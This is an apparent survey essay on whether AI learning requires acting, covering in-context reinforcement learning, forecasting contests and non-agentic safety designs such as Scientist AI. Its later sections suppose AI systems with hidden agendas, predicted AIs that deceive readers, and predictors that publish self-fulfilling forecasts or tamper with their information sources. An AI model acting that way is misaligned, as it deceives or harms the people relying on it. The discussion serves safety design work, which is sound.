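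A real test would be difficult to set up. Physics, statistics and computing all use linear algebra, so removing it from the training text would weaken the model in general. Developers could instead train a model only on text written before mathematicians developed matrices in the nineteenth century, but there would be far less of it. Either way, they could then give one copy of the model linear algebra textbooks in its input and train another copy further on the same textbooks. If only the second copy could answer the hard questions, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's claim about weights. If neither could, the model might be too weak. Both copies would have learned by reading, though, so neither result would show that a learner has to act.

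### Learning new rules with frozen weights

Researchers have tried something close to Byrnes's Breakout example. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the whole training histories of reinforcement learning agents, from early failures to mastery, on thousands of small tasks. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history so far, by minimising

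L = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t, oₜ is what it observed, and hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before, including rewards. The agents improved over time, so to predict their later actions well, the network had to take that improvement into account.

In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key on a 9 × 9 grid and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training. With its weights frozen, the network still learned by trial and error to solve mostly new combinations almost perfectly, in fewer attempts than the agents it had imitated. It needed two to four complete attempts in its input to learn well. A network trained only on recordings of experts failed to explore in most of the tests, presumably because experts already know where to go.

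The researchers also gave a network ten levers to choose from and 100 tries. The reward was usually behind an odd-numbered lever during training and an even-numbered one in the test. The network did nearly as well as the method it had learned from, so it hadn't just learned to prefer odd numbers.

*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* disputes that these experiments show reinforcement learning inside a frozen network. One suggestion in the discussion of that post is that the network might copy its previous attempt whenever that attempt went well. Byrnes makes a similar objection to the whole line of research. He argues that if you watch a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point in a video game, you may beat the monster in five minutes without having learned anything about how to learn. He proposes ending the recordings while the agents are still improving,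 to see whether the network goes on to do better than anything in them. Laskin and colleagues recorded their agents until they had mastered the tasks, so their results don't answer this question.

The levers and the key show that a frozen network can improve by trial and error, but these tasks require very little learning. For the levers, a player only has to remember how often it has tried each one and its average reward, which is 20 numbers in all. For the grid, it can search the squares it hasn't visited and go back to the ones where it found a reward. Neither task requires new concepts that build on one another. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as settled that some agents can solve new tasks from their history of actions and observations, without any change to their weights. That is compatible with Byrnes's view if the tasks are simple enough.

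ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a harder test of the same ability. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trying what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading model around the time of release was 0.50%. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That score was obtained with the foundation's standard harness, the software it uses to connect models to the games when comparing them on equal terms.

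Nobody retrains these models between moves, so they must work out the rules from their input. The scores are strong evidence that a network with frozen weights can learn something substantial by acting. They are weaker evidence on Byrnes's central claim, because a person can learn the rules of a small game quickly, while a new science takes years. The improvement between March and September also came from new models with new weights. Their developers may have trained them on similar games or on exploring in general, in which case millions of weight updates helped make them quick learners.

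On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's input. If those features account for the difference, the same frozen network learned far more from its experience when software helped it keep the right information. This supports the view that models can learn through notes, at least for problems of this size. But a new copy of the model would have to discover the rules again unless somebody gave it those notes.

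### Putting new ideas into the weights

Retraining avoids the limits of frozen weights. One commenter had long argued that learning from the input alone wouldn't be enough, but found that this belief had made their predictions about AI worse. They now lean towards thinking that small changes will be enough, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning.

One way to do this is to train a model to answer without its notes as it would have answered with them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.8 with its notes and 0.1 without them. Its log loss is 0.32 bits with the notes and 3.32 bits without. If the training works perfectly, the loss stays at 0.32 bits even after the model's developers delete the notes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this method and several others, such as training a model on further conclusions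 it has drawn from what it has read.

Retraining risks catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns a new task gets much worse at old ones. The same essay argues that this is now a smaller problem, because large models already trained on a lot of text forget less. It argues that current models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts can learn the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have practised a huge number of tasks, but they can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that practice might suggest.

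One practical obstacle is the expense of updating a large model's weights often, or separately for each user. The essay leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval of old documents and retraining would be enough, or whether AI needs learning systems that work together across all timescales, as they do in brains. It also notes that a model may not need continual learning to reach a particular goal. Even if a mathematician learns a new field more efficiently than a language model does, the model may still discover something in it.

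Byrnes accepts that a model trained repeatedly on its own output would be a continual learner by his definition, but he doesn't think a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader mentioned a recent system that had done well in mathematics, he replied that it relied on a proof checker, while people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. He was willing to wait and see who was right.

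Retraining a model on its own reasoning also gives it no new observations, so the retraining can only make permanent what the model could already work out. To learn something lasting about the outside world, the model needs new data from people or from its own actions.

### Training on the model's own actions

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from experience through rewards, but many environments don't provide any. A website may accept a form without showing whether the details were right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested whether a model can learn from the results of its actions without rewards. Their method has four steps:

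1. They take recordings of an expert doing a task and have the model suggest other actions at each point.
2. They carry out these actions and record what happens, such as an error message after an invalid date.
3. They train the model to predict each result from the situation and the action, using ordinary next-token prediction.
4. They train it to imitate the expert.

They compared this with imitation alone in eight environments, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a simulated online shop, the new method raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2% and the largest model's from 47.3% to 58.6%. In the same shop, the new method with one-eighth of the expert recordings did better than imitation with all of them. In simulated household tasks that differed from the training tasks, the largest model succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 63.3% for imitation alone.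 The gain was smaller on a more difficult set of web tasks, where the largest model's success rate rose from 4.9% to 8.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared training on explanations written with and without seeing the results of alternative actions. The largest model saw the results of its own suggestions and of the expert's action, then explained why the expert's choice was better. After training on these explanations, it succeeded in the shop 58.2% of the time. When it explained the expert's actions without seeing the results of the alternatives, training on the explanations reduced its success rate from 47.3% to 25.0%. The researchers suggest that such explanations may contain invented facts. The comparison is good evidence that observed results can teach a model something that its own reasoning doesn't supply.

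These are measures of success at tasks. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), researchers from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College also measured how well the models predicted. They let a model attempt each training task several times and recorded every action and what the model observed next. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it to think about an action and predict the next observation. A separate network, E, turned the predicted text ŝ and the real text s into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The distance between them was

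d = 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)),

and in most of the training the model earned a reward of 1 if d was below a set threshold and 0 otherwise. This is the reverse of a curiosity reward for prediction errors. The model couldn't collect easy rewards by choosing a boring place to look, because the recordings already existed.

The researchers tested this on household tasks in a text game and on customer service with a simulated customer. They checked predictions both automatically and with human judges, who didn't know which model had made each one. The judges accepted a prediction only if it contained everything important for the task.

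| Measure | Household tasks, before | Household tasks, after | Customer service, before | Customer service, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, automatic check | 16.8% | 76.2% | 18.9% | 73.8% |
| Correct predictions, human judges | 11% | 67% | 13% | 61% |
| Tasks completed | 13.0% | 32.6% | 31.9% | 38.8% |

The models became much better at predicting the results of actions, and they completed more tasks without being rewarded for success. A model trained on the same recordings but rewarded only for writing its answers in the right format completed 15.1% of the household tasks and 32.2% of the customer service tasks, so most of the gain in task completion came from learning to predict.

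The training method also mattered. Ordinary next-token training on the same household recordings reduced the share of tasks completed to 2.8%. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.3% to 67.2%, while the reinforcement learning method lowered it only to 74.9%. Zhang and colleagues' models did benefit from next-token training on the results of actions, but those models then trained on expert recordings as well. A system that learns continually would go through many rounds of training, so even small losses could add up.

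In both studies, the researchers let the models act as they normally would, recorded the results and trained the models on the recordings afterwards. This was between passive and fully agentic learning, because the models helped produce their data but didn't choose their actions to learn as much as possible. Another model could have trained on the same recordings without acting at all.

The second study trained the household model either on its own actions or on actions produced by a script, then tested it on the kinds of task it had trained on. The model completed 16.2% of these tasks before training, 26.5% after training on the script's actions and 34.4% after training on its own. Training on the script's actions therefore produced a little over half the gain of training on its own. But the model's own data worked only because the researchers had removed most of the easily predicted examples.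 Without this filtering, its success rate was 3.1% with its own data and 22.0% with the script's. On average, 43.2% of its own actions had been invalid, and the results of these dominated the training.

This result comes from one small model in one text game, and the comparison measures tasks completed, not correct predictions. One likely reason the model's own data helped more is that it included the results of the kinds of action the model tended to take, including its mistakes. An agent needs to know these results, just as a kitten needs to know how its own steps change what it sees. A system that only forecasts the results of other people's actions would probably gain much less from learning the results of its own.

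## What forecasting contests show

Household tasks and video games test how well a system predicts a small, artificial world. Researchers can compare how well AI systems and people predict the real world by asking both about events that haven't happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. Two organisations run large contests of this kind. Some entrants search the web, some reason at length and some do neither, so the results also give some idea of whether searching and reasoning improve forecasts.

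### How the contests work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has two types of question. Market questions, such as whether a certain person will be president by a certain date, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program writes the dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. An example would be whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today.

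ForecastBench scores forecasts by squared error, the Brier score. It adjusts for how hard the questions were, because forecasters who answer different questions would otherwise be impossible to compare. It also converts the result into a Brier Index,

BI = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)),

so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. Entrants submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answers, which protects against leaks. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits.

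The human benchmark is a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a benchmark called FutureEval, which combines a leaderboard of AI models, tournaments for forecasting bots, and comparisons with people (Metaculus, 2026). In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots couldn't see their forecasts.

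Metaculus compares the ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't earn a bot its place. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what then happened. If the bots said 60% and the humans said 75%, the score is about −22. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

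### Against the public, the experts and the crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reports that leading models predicted better than members of the public without forecasting expertise. Superforecasters were still more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

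By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead had shrunk so much that the organisers couldn't tell whether it was real. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from Cassi AI came closest to the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on market questions. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least this large would appear 41% of the time if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

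However, the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The newer systems have faced different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

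Metaculus avoids this problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the bot team scored between −8.9 and −20.0. A score of −20.0 means the bot team gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did, on a geometric average. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

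The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest in which people and bots compete. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, treats such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

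The Cup ranking is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it also rewards answering more questions, which is easier for a bot than for a person. A simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, and every entrant who beat it was among the 54 who had answered the most questions. The Cup is impressive evidence of what AI systems can do in open competition, but the head-to-head comparison is better evidence of their accuracy.

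Market prices combine the judgments of many traders and are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, so they can copy it. Of those with enough answers to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, if 500 forecasters were exactly as good as the price, about 25 would seem to beat it by luck at the usual 5% level.

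AI developers have also reportedly made large profits on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. Such profits suggest that an AI can sometimes find mispriced bets. But traders, unlike contestants, can choose which questions to bet on, and newspapers rarely report on traders who lose their money.

By late 2026, the best AI systems had overtaken the public and were about level with expert forecasters. They had not shown in live contests that they could reliably beat a market price they had already seen. Neither the AI systems nor the human experts ran experiments to reach their level of accuracy, so reaching it on these questions evidently doesn't require intervention, though it may still require choosing what to read.

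### What search adds

The most useful comparison changes one component while keeping the model the same. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model takes up to ten steps, and at each one it can search the web, open a page, fetch data or submit its forecast. It also keeps a short record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and what it still needs to find out. The system runs five times on each question and averages the results.

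Murphy tested it on 400 past ForecastBench questions, which had 791 outcomes because some questions had several end dates. The questions were all recent enough that the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Search was a greater risk, since a page found today may describe what happened after the forecast date. Murphy filtered search results by date, used a language model to detect leaks, cut off the data at the forecast date and blocked the sites that gave the answers. A later check found leaks in about 1.5% of cases.

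The table gives the Brier Index for several versions, none of which saw market prices:

| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
| No web search | 68.7 | 61.1 | 64.9 |
| No search or data tools | 67.8 | 59.8 | 63.8 |
| Five searches at once, then a forecast | 78.7 | 51.9 | 65.3 |
| No running record of the evidence | 74.6 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
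| Weaker model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 73.2 | 61.0 | 67.1 |
| Weaker model (Kimi) | 74.1 | 58.8 | 66.5 |

Removing search lowered the overall score by 4.6 points, and removing search, the data tools and the step-by-step process together lowered it by 5.6. Nearly all the benefit of search was on market questions, where looking things up halved the average squared error, from 0.104 for the model answering from memory to about 0.052 for the full system. Search made no significant difference on dataset questions.

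Always answering 50% would score 50. The model scored 13.8 points more than that from memory, and the full system another 5.6, so about 70% of the total gain needed no lookup. That share probably overstates how much the model's memory contributed, because a forecaster who knows almost nothing can score above 50 by using base rates. On the dataset questions, giving the usual frequency for each kind of question scored 58.3. The model scored only 1.5 points more than that from memory, and another 2.0 with search and tools.

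The effects of the separate parts can't be added up, because good search helps a model less if the model can't keep track of what it found. But a weaker model with the full system did better than the stronger model without search. Within this range of models, access to recent information helped more than using a better model.

Much of this benefit could come from the news rather than from the model's freedom to search for it. A passive learner given today's newspapers would also know about events after Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended. The version that made five searches at once is a partial test, because it had to choose all its queries before seeing any results. On market questions, it did at least as well as the full system, so following up on earlier results gave no measurable advantage there.

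On dataset questions, the full system beat the version that searched all at once by 9.9 points in the raw scores and 9.2 in Murphy's paired comparison. But that version also did much worse than the model answering from memory, so something about the search results or the procedure seems to have made its forecasts worse. The difference therefore may not measure how much a system gains by choosing its next search well.

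### When looking things up helps

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, made a similar comparison with ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Each model gave forecasts at five points in a market's life, with and without search, for 15,000 forecasts in total. It couldn't see the market price. The researchers compared its squared error with the market's:

skill = 1 − (model's average error / market's average error).

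Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.52, and its squared error fell from about 59% above the market's to 7% above. GPT-5.2's squared error fell from about 39% above the market's to 25% above. No model beat the market overall, though four did shortly after markets opened, when few people had traded.

The improvement from search averaged about 0.06 just after opening and 1.18 just before closing. By then, news reports may nearly settle the answer, and a model without search has no access to them. But the scoring exaggerates the difference. Market prices are very accurate near the end, so the formula divides by a small number. This turns a modest change in a model's error into a large change in its score.

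Search also made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. It helped every model on economic and sports questions but made seven of the ten less accurate on politics. On politics, GPT-5.2 was almost exactly as accurate as the market without search, but much less accurate with it. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each category had only 30 markets, so some of these differences may be luck. Still, they fit the earlier point that extra information helps only if a system can judge how useful it is.

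Metaculus's own comparison gave a less clear result. Its eleven bots all used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but did research in different ways, and one did none. The bot that used the news service AskNews averaged 3.23 points (interval −0.29 to 6.76). It scored higher than the bot that did no research, but their intervals overlapped. Even a tournament with about 300 questions can be too small to detect a moderate benefit.

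### Thinking longer and using better software

The evidence on extended reasoning is mixed too. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, with the same prompt. The higher-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the pairs aren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. The higher-reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points, and the standard version scored 4.6. The scores were 8.6 and 6.5 for GPT-5.2, and 8.9 and 6.2 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

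Murphy found no significant difference when he changed the model's thinking budget to medium, possibly because his system already gave the model several rounds to reconsider and averaged five attempts, so more thinking in each round added little. Neither study compares reasoning with no reasoning, since the standard versions may also do some reasoning.

The software around a model can matter as much as its reasoning setting. In early 2025, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, with better prompts, tools and other software added, came 8th in a Metaculus tournament. Metaculus's own simple GPT-4o bot came 44th, second to last. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with more elaborate software beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. But choosing the top five after the results are in exaggerates the software's effect, because those bots were probably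 also lucky.

These systems often combine search, repeated reasoning and averaging, so their success doesn't show which part caused it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes it mainly to speed of research. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. A person could have read the same documents, but few would have had the time. The paper estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week.

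### Training on questions with known answers

Resolved questions can also serve as training data. Developers give a model a question and information from before the outcome, let it reason and state a probability, and reward it according to what happened.

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues worked on a simpler version of this, which trains a model to prefer whichever of its own forecasts came closer to the outcome. Such training has brought small open models close to older commercial ones. Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions that its developers had kept out of training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.211. These scores are about 57.7 and 54.1 on the Brier Index. The two systems differ in more than training, so the 3.6-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of training.

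The British company Mantic reports that reinforcement learning raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on past questions from Metaculus's second tournament of 2025. On this scale, answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger general model. Mantic sells forecasts, and nobody has yet confirmed the gain in a live contest.

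The benefits of training on outcomes may disappear when a system can also see the crowd's forecasts. In Murphy's comparison on 418 ForecastBench outcomes, Foresight-32B was statistically indistinguishable from a baseline that copied market prices and used base rates for everything else. Training on outcomes can evidently improve a model's judgment a lot without giving it information that the market lacks.

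### Why the contests leave the larger question open

Searching is a weak form of acting because it only retrieves existing documents and doesn't change the events they describe. In the fertiliser example, a system that searches can find a published trial but can't order a new one.

The questions also favour systems that keep up with the news. All the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had answers by May 2026, and half the markets in *TimeSeek* lasted less than about three months. Over such short periods, it helps a lot to know the present situation and how often such situations change. Predicting the result of a new kind of experiment, or the effect of an untried policy, may require knowledge of causes that news reports don't contain.

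Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election. The test was about a year old when the essay appeared in November 2026, so newer systems may do better. But even a perfect conditional forecast might not show how the win itself affects the market if the party tends to win when the economy is already weak.

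The rapid improvement between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show how much acting helps either, because newer systems also have better models, more recent training data, more computation and better software. If an agent with a 2026 model beats a 2024 model that can't act, the agent's ability to act might explain all, some or none of the difference.

A fair test would hold constant the model, its training data, the questions, the date of each forecast and the total amount of computation, including any spent on fruitless searches. It would also hide market prices and other people's forecasts. The test could use four copies of the model. The first would answer from memory, and the second would read a standard selection of recent documents. The third would choose its own documents one at a time, and the fourth would read those same documents in the same order. Comparing the second with the third would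 measure how much the choice of documents matters. Comparing the third with the fourth would show whether the forecaster has to choose the documents itself, as in Markant and Gureckis's experiment with people.

The test would need many questions. With 99, Metaculus's spring interval extended 3.6 points on either side of the average. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 1,300 questions if the scores varied as much. To test intervention as well, some questions would have to concern things a system can experiment on, such as crop yields or chemical reactions. One copy of the system could order small trials before forecasting, and another could read the results.

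## Whether the benefits can be had without building an agent

Several proposals for safer AI are meant to keep the predictive benefits of acting without the goals. Usually a separate program or people do the acting, so that the part that answers questions has nothing to gain from its answers.

### A world model and an inference machine

The most detailed of these proposals is Scientist AI. Its lead designer is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, the nonprofit developing it. As Bengio and colleagues described it in 2025, the system has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

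A theory gets more weight the better it explains the data and the shorter it is. As in Solomonoff's method, every extra bit of length halves the weight. The inference machine then takes a weighted average of what the theories predict. Suppose two equally short theories explain all the records about a new drug equally well, but only one of them implies that the drug damages the liver. An ordinary network may learn either theory and give a confident answer. Averaging gives a 50% probability of liver damage, so a doctor can see that the records don't settle the matter.

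The world model and the inference machine would both be neural networks, since nobody can list every theory and add up all the predictions exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect this division to save data. The rules of Go fit on about a page, but playing well takes a large network. A program that has the rules can generate as many practice games as its computers allow. The world model would likewise generate imaginary cases for the inference machine to practise on. As with Dreamer 4, this practice adds no new observations.

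Finding good theories in the first place is harder. Bengio and colleagues compare it to trying to find all the mountains in the world when you can barely see and have only an altimeter, where high ground stands for theories that explain the data well. The searcher can guess where other peaks might be from the ones already found, but can't be sure of finding them all. They suggest giving the system every theory scientists have already proposed, so that it at least considers those. To go beyond them, it would have to search well on its own, so this design still needs a learned way of choosing what to think about. As of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on small problems with short theories.

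### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, affordances (the ways it can affect the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be to report probabilities. LawZero describes the principle as separating understanding, however deep, from preferences about how the world turns out.

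A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained with log loss to sort photographs of cats and dogs has no such preference. But Bengio and colleagues would say it had one if its designers gave cats twice as much weight as dogs.

The system also has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one question to the next. Its training data are fixed, so training can reduce its loss only by changing its weights. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one, and therefore less probable. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable. However, this penalty applies to theories about the world, and a goal could instead arise in the network that approximates them.

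### The safety case of 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses that possibility with a stricter design and a theorem. Software labels the training data before the predictor learns from them, marking most text as something that somebody said. If a textbook claims that a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, the training data record only that the textbook made the claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug works. A user could then ask about the drug itself, which addresses Byrnes's worry about models that answer as a textbook would.

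The researchers also say that developers may train the predictor to forecast what its own answers would cause, but may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on what those answers actually cause. Picking the version that did best in a live forecasting contest would break this rule, because the results come after the forecasts are published and could be influenced by them. That may be harmless when few people read the forecasts, but it wouldn't be if banks and governments acted on them.

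The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. Here "dangerous" means that even behind a safety filter, its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit. The researchers sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band, then

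P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the filter to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

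They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If 1% of the predictors in a band made this mistake, R would be at least 1%, and the theorem would guarantee nothing once C reached 100.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its work as a formal safety case, but R and C can't be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. The paper doesn't report on a trained predictor. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

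### Two designs that start from existing methods

Developers could instead use an ordinary pretrained language model and give it the beginning of a document whose likely continuation contains the answer they need. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues studied this approach, known as conditioning a predictive model, in 2023. For example, Barak suggested giving a model a year of physics papers and asking for the next one. The approach needs no new kind of training, and next-word prediction on a fixed body of text doesn't reward a model for its effects on readers.

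The difficulty is that the model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. Suppose a user types the heading of a review article from 2040 that announces a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Most documents that begin this way are fiction. If the model assigns fiction a probability of 95%, about 19 in 20 of its continuations will describe an invented cure. The model might also infer from the date that an AI wrote the article, and predict what that AI would write. If the predicted AI has goals and deceives its readers, the continuation could be deceptive too.

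Another option is to let a system explore during training and remove the curiosity reward afterwards, which Byrnes thinks is probably possible. But removing the reward only stops further training on it. It doesn't change the weights, so any habits the reward produced would remain.

A cleaner version would use two networks. A curious explorer would collect the data, and developers would then train a new predictor on it and delete the explorer. The predictor would never have earned a reward for acting. The explorer would still be an agent while it ran, so this approach is safest if the explorer can be much less capable than the predictor. Yarats and colleagues did something similar, though they trained new agents on the collected data instead of a predictor.

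### Experiments for people to run

None of these designs can settle a question like the fertiliser one if the existing records fit both explanations. Bengio and colleagues therefore want Scientist AI to propose experiments. People would run them and add the results to the data, and the system would then update its theories and propose further experiments.

To train the part that makes the proposals, they would simulate experiments inside the world model:

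1. Pick a possible experiment.
2. Draw a theory at random according to its weight.
3. Draw a result that this theory makes likely.
4. Calculate log₂ [p(result | theory) / p(result)], which measures how strongly the result points to that theory.

The average information gained over many simulations is the experiment's expected information gain. Suppose the system gives equal weight to the theory that the fertiliser works and the theory that only the soil matters. The proposed experiment is to treat one of two similar plots, chosen at random. The probability that the treated plot yields more than the other is 0.9 if the fertiliser works and 0.5 if only the soil matters, so the overall probability is 0.7.

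| Theory drawn | Treated plot | Share of simulations | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser works | yields more | 45% | 0.36 |
| Fertiliser works | yields less | 5% | −1.58 |
| Only soil matters | yields more | 25% | −0.49 |
| Only soil matters | yields less | 25% | 0.74 |

The average is about 0.15 bits. Another survey of farmers who decided for themselves whether to buy the fertiliser would score zero, because both theories predict the same answers. A generator network would learn to propose experiments more often when they are likely to provide more information.

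A critic can rightly object that the generator is already acting, because its proposals change what people do and training selects the proposals for what those changes will reveal. The whole cycle of proposing experiments and learning from them is agentic learning, even though people carry out the trials. Scientist AI therefore includes agentic learning, but it confines the choice of experiments to one component, separate from the inference machine.

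This arrangement is still much safer than rewarding a system for what its experiments achieve. The generator's score comes from a simulation, so it can't raise the score by persuading people to run a trial or by interfering with the results. If developers rewarded it whenever people accepted a proposal, it could learn to make dull or risky experiments sound attractive. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system might also propose experiments that tamper with the source of its information. They would rule these out and have the system treat its own computing as outside the world it is studying.

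Information gain also doesn't measure harm. For example, deliberately infecting a city would teach researchers a lot about a vaccine. The designers would have the predictor estimate the harm from each proposed experiment and reject the dangerous ones, and people could still refuse to run any of the others.

Conditioning largely escapes the objection, because training never rewards the model for what an experiment reveals. If a user asks for the next entry in a great chemist's notebook, the model predicts what the chemist would try. The model is still imitating an agent, though, because the chemist chose her experiments for their effects. The curious explorer doesn't escape the objection, because its training rewards it for what its actions bring about, but the separate predictor trained on the explorer's records does.

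### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A warning that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, as in the earlier example. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if the published forecast is below 30%, and a 99% chance otherwise. Published forecasts of 5% and 99% would then both be correct.

The average log loss is 0.29 bits for the 5% forecast and 0.08 bits for the 99% forecast, and a lower loss is better. If developers reward the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it can get a better score by publishing the 99% forecast and ruining the bank. The 2026 training rule removes that incentive but still leaves two correct forecasts to choose from.

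In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking instead how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast, which in this example is 5%. A second copy of the system could then assess whether publishing that answer would do harm. But the imagined situation has to be consistent with the system's information. If the system gives that situation a probability of zero, the probability of any event in it is undefined, and training can't favour one answer over another.

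The 2026 version has the predictor consider the effect of each forecast it might publish. A forecast q is consistent if

q = P(event | someone publishes q).

Ordinary program code then chooses among the consistent forecasts by written rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. Here the rules would pick 5%. The system as a whole still chooses an output for its effects, but people can inspect the code and rules it uses to choose.

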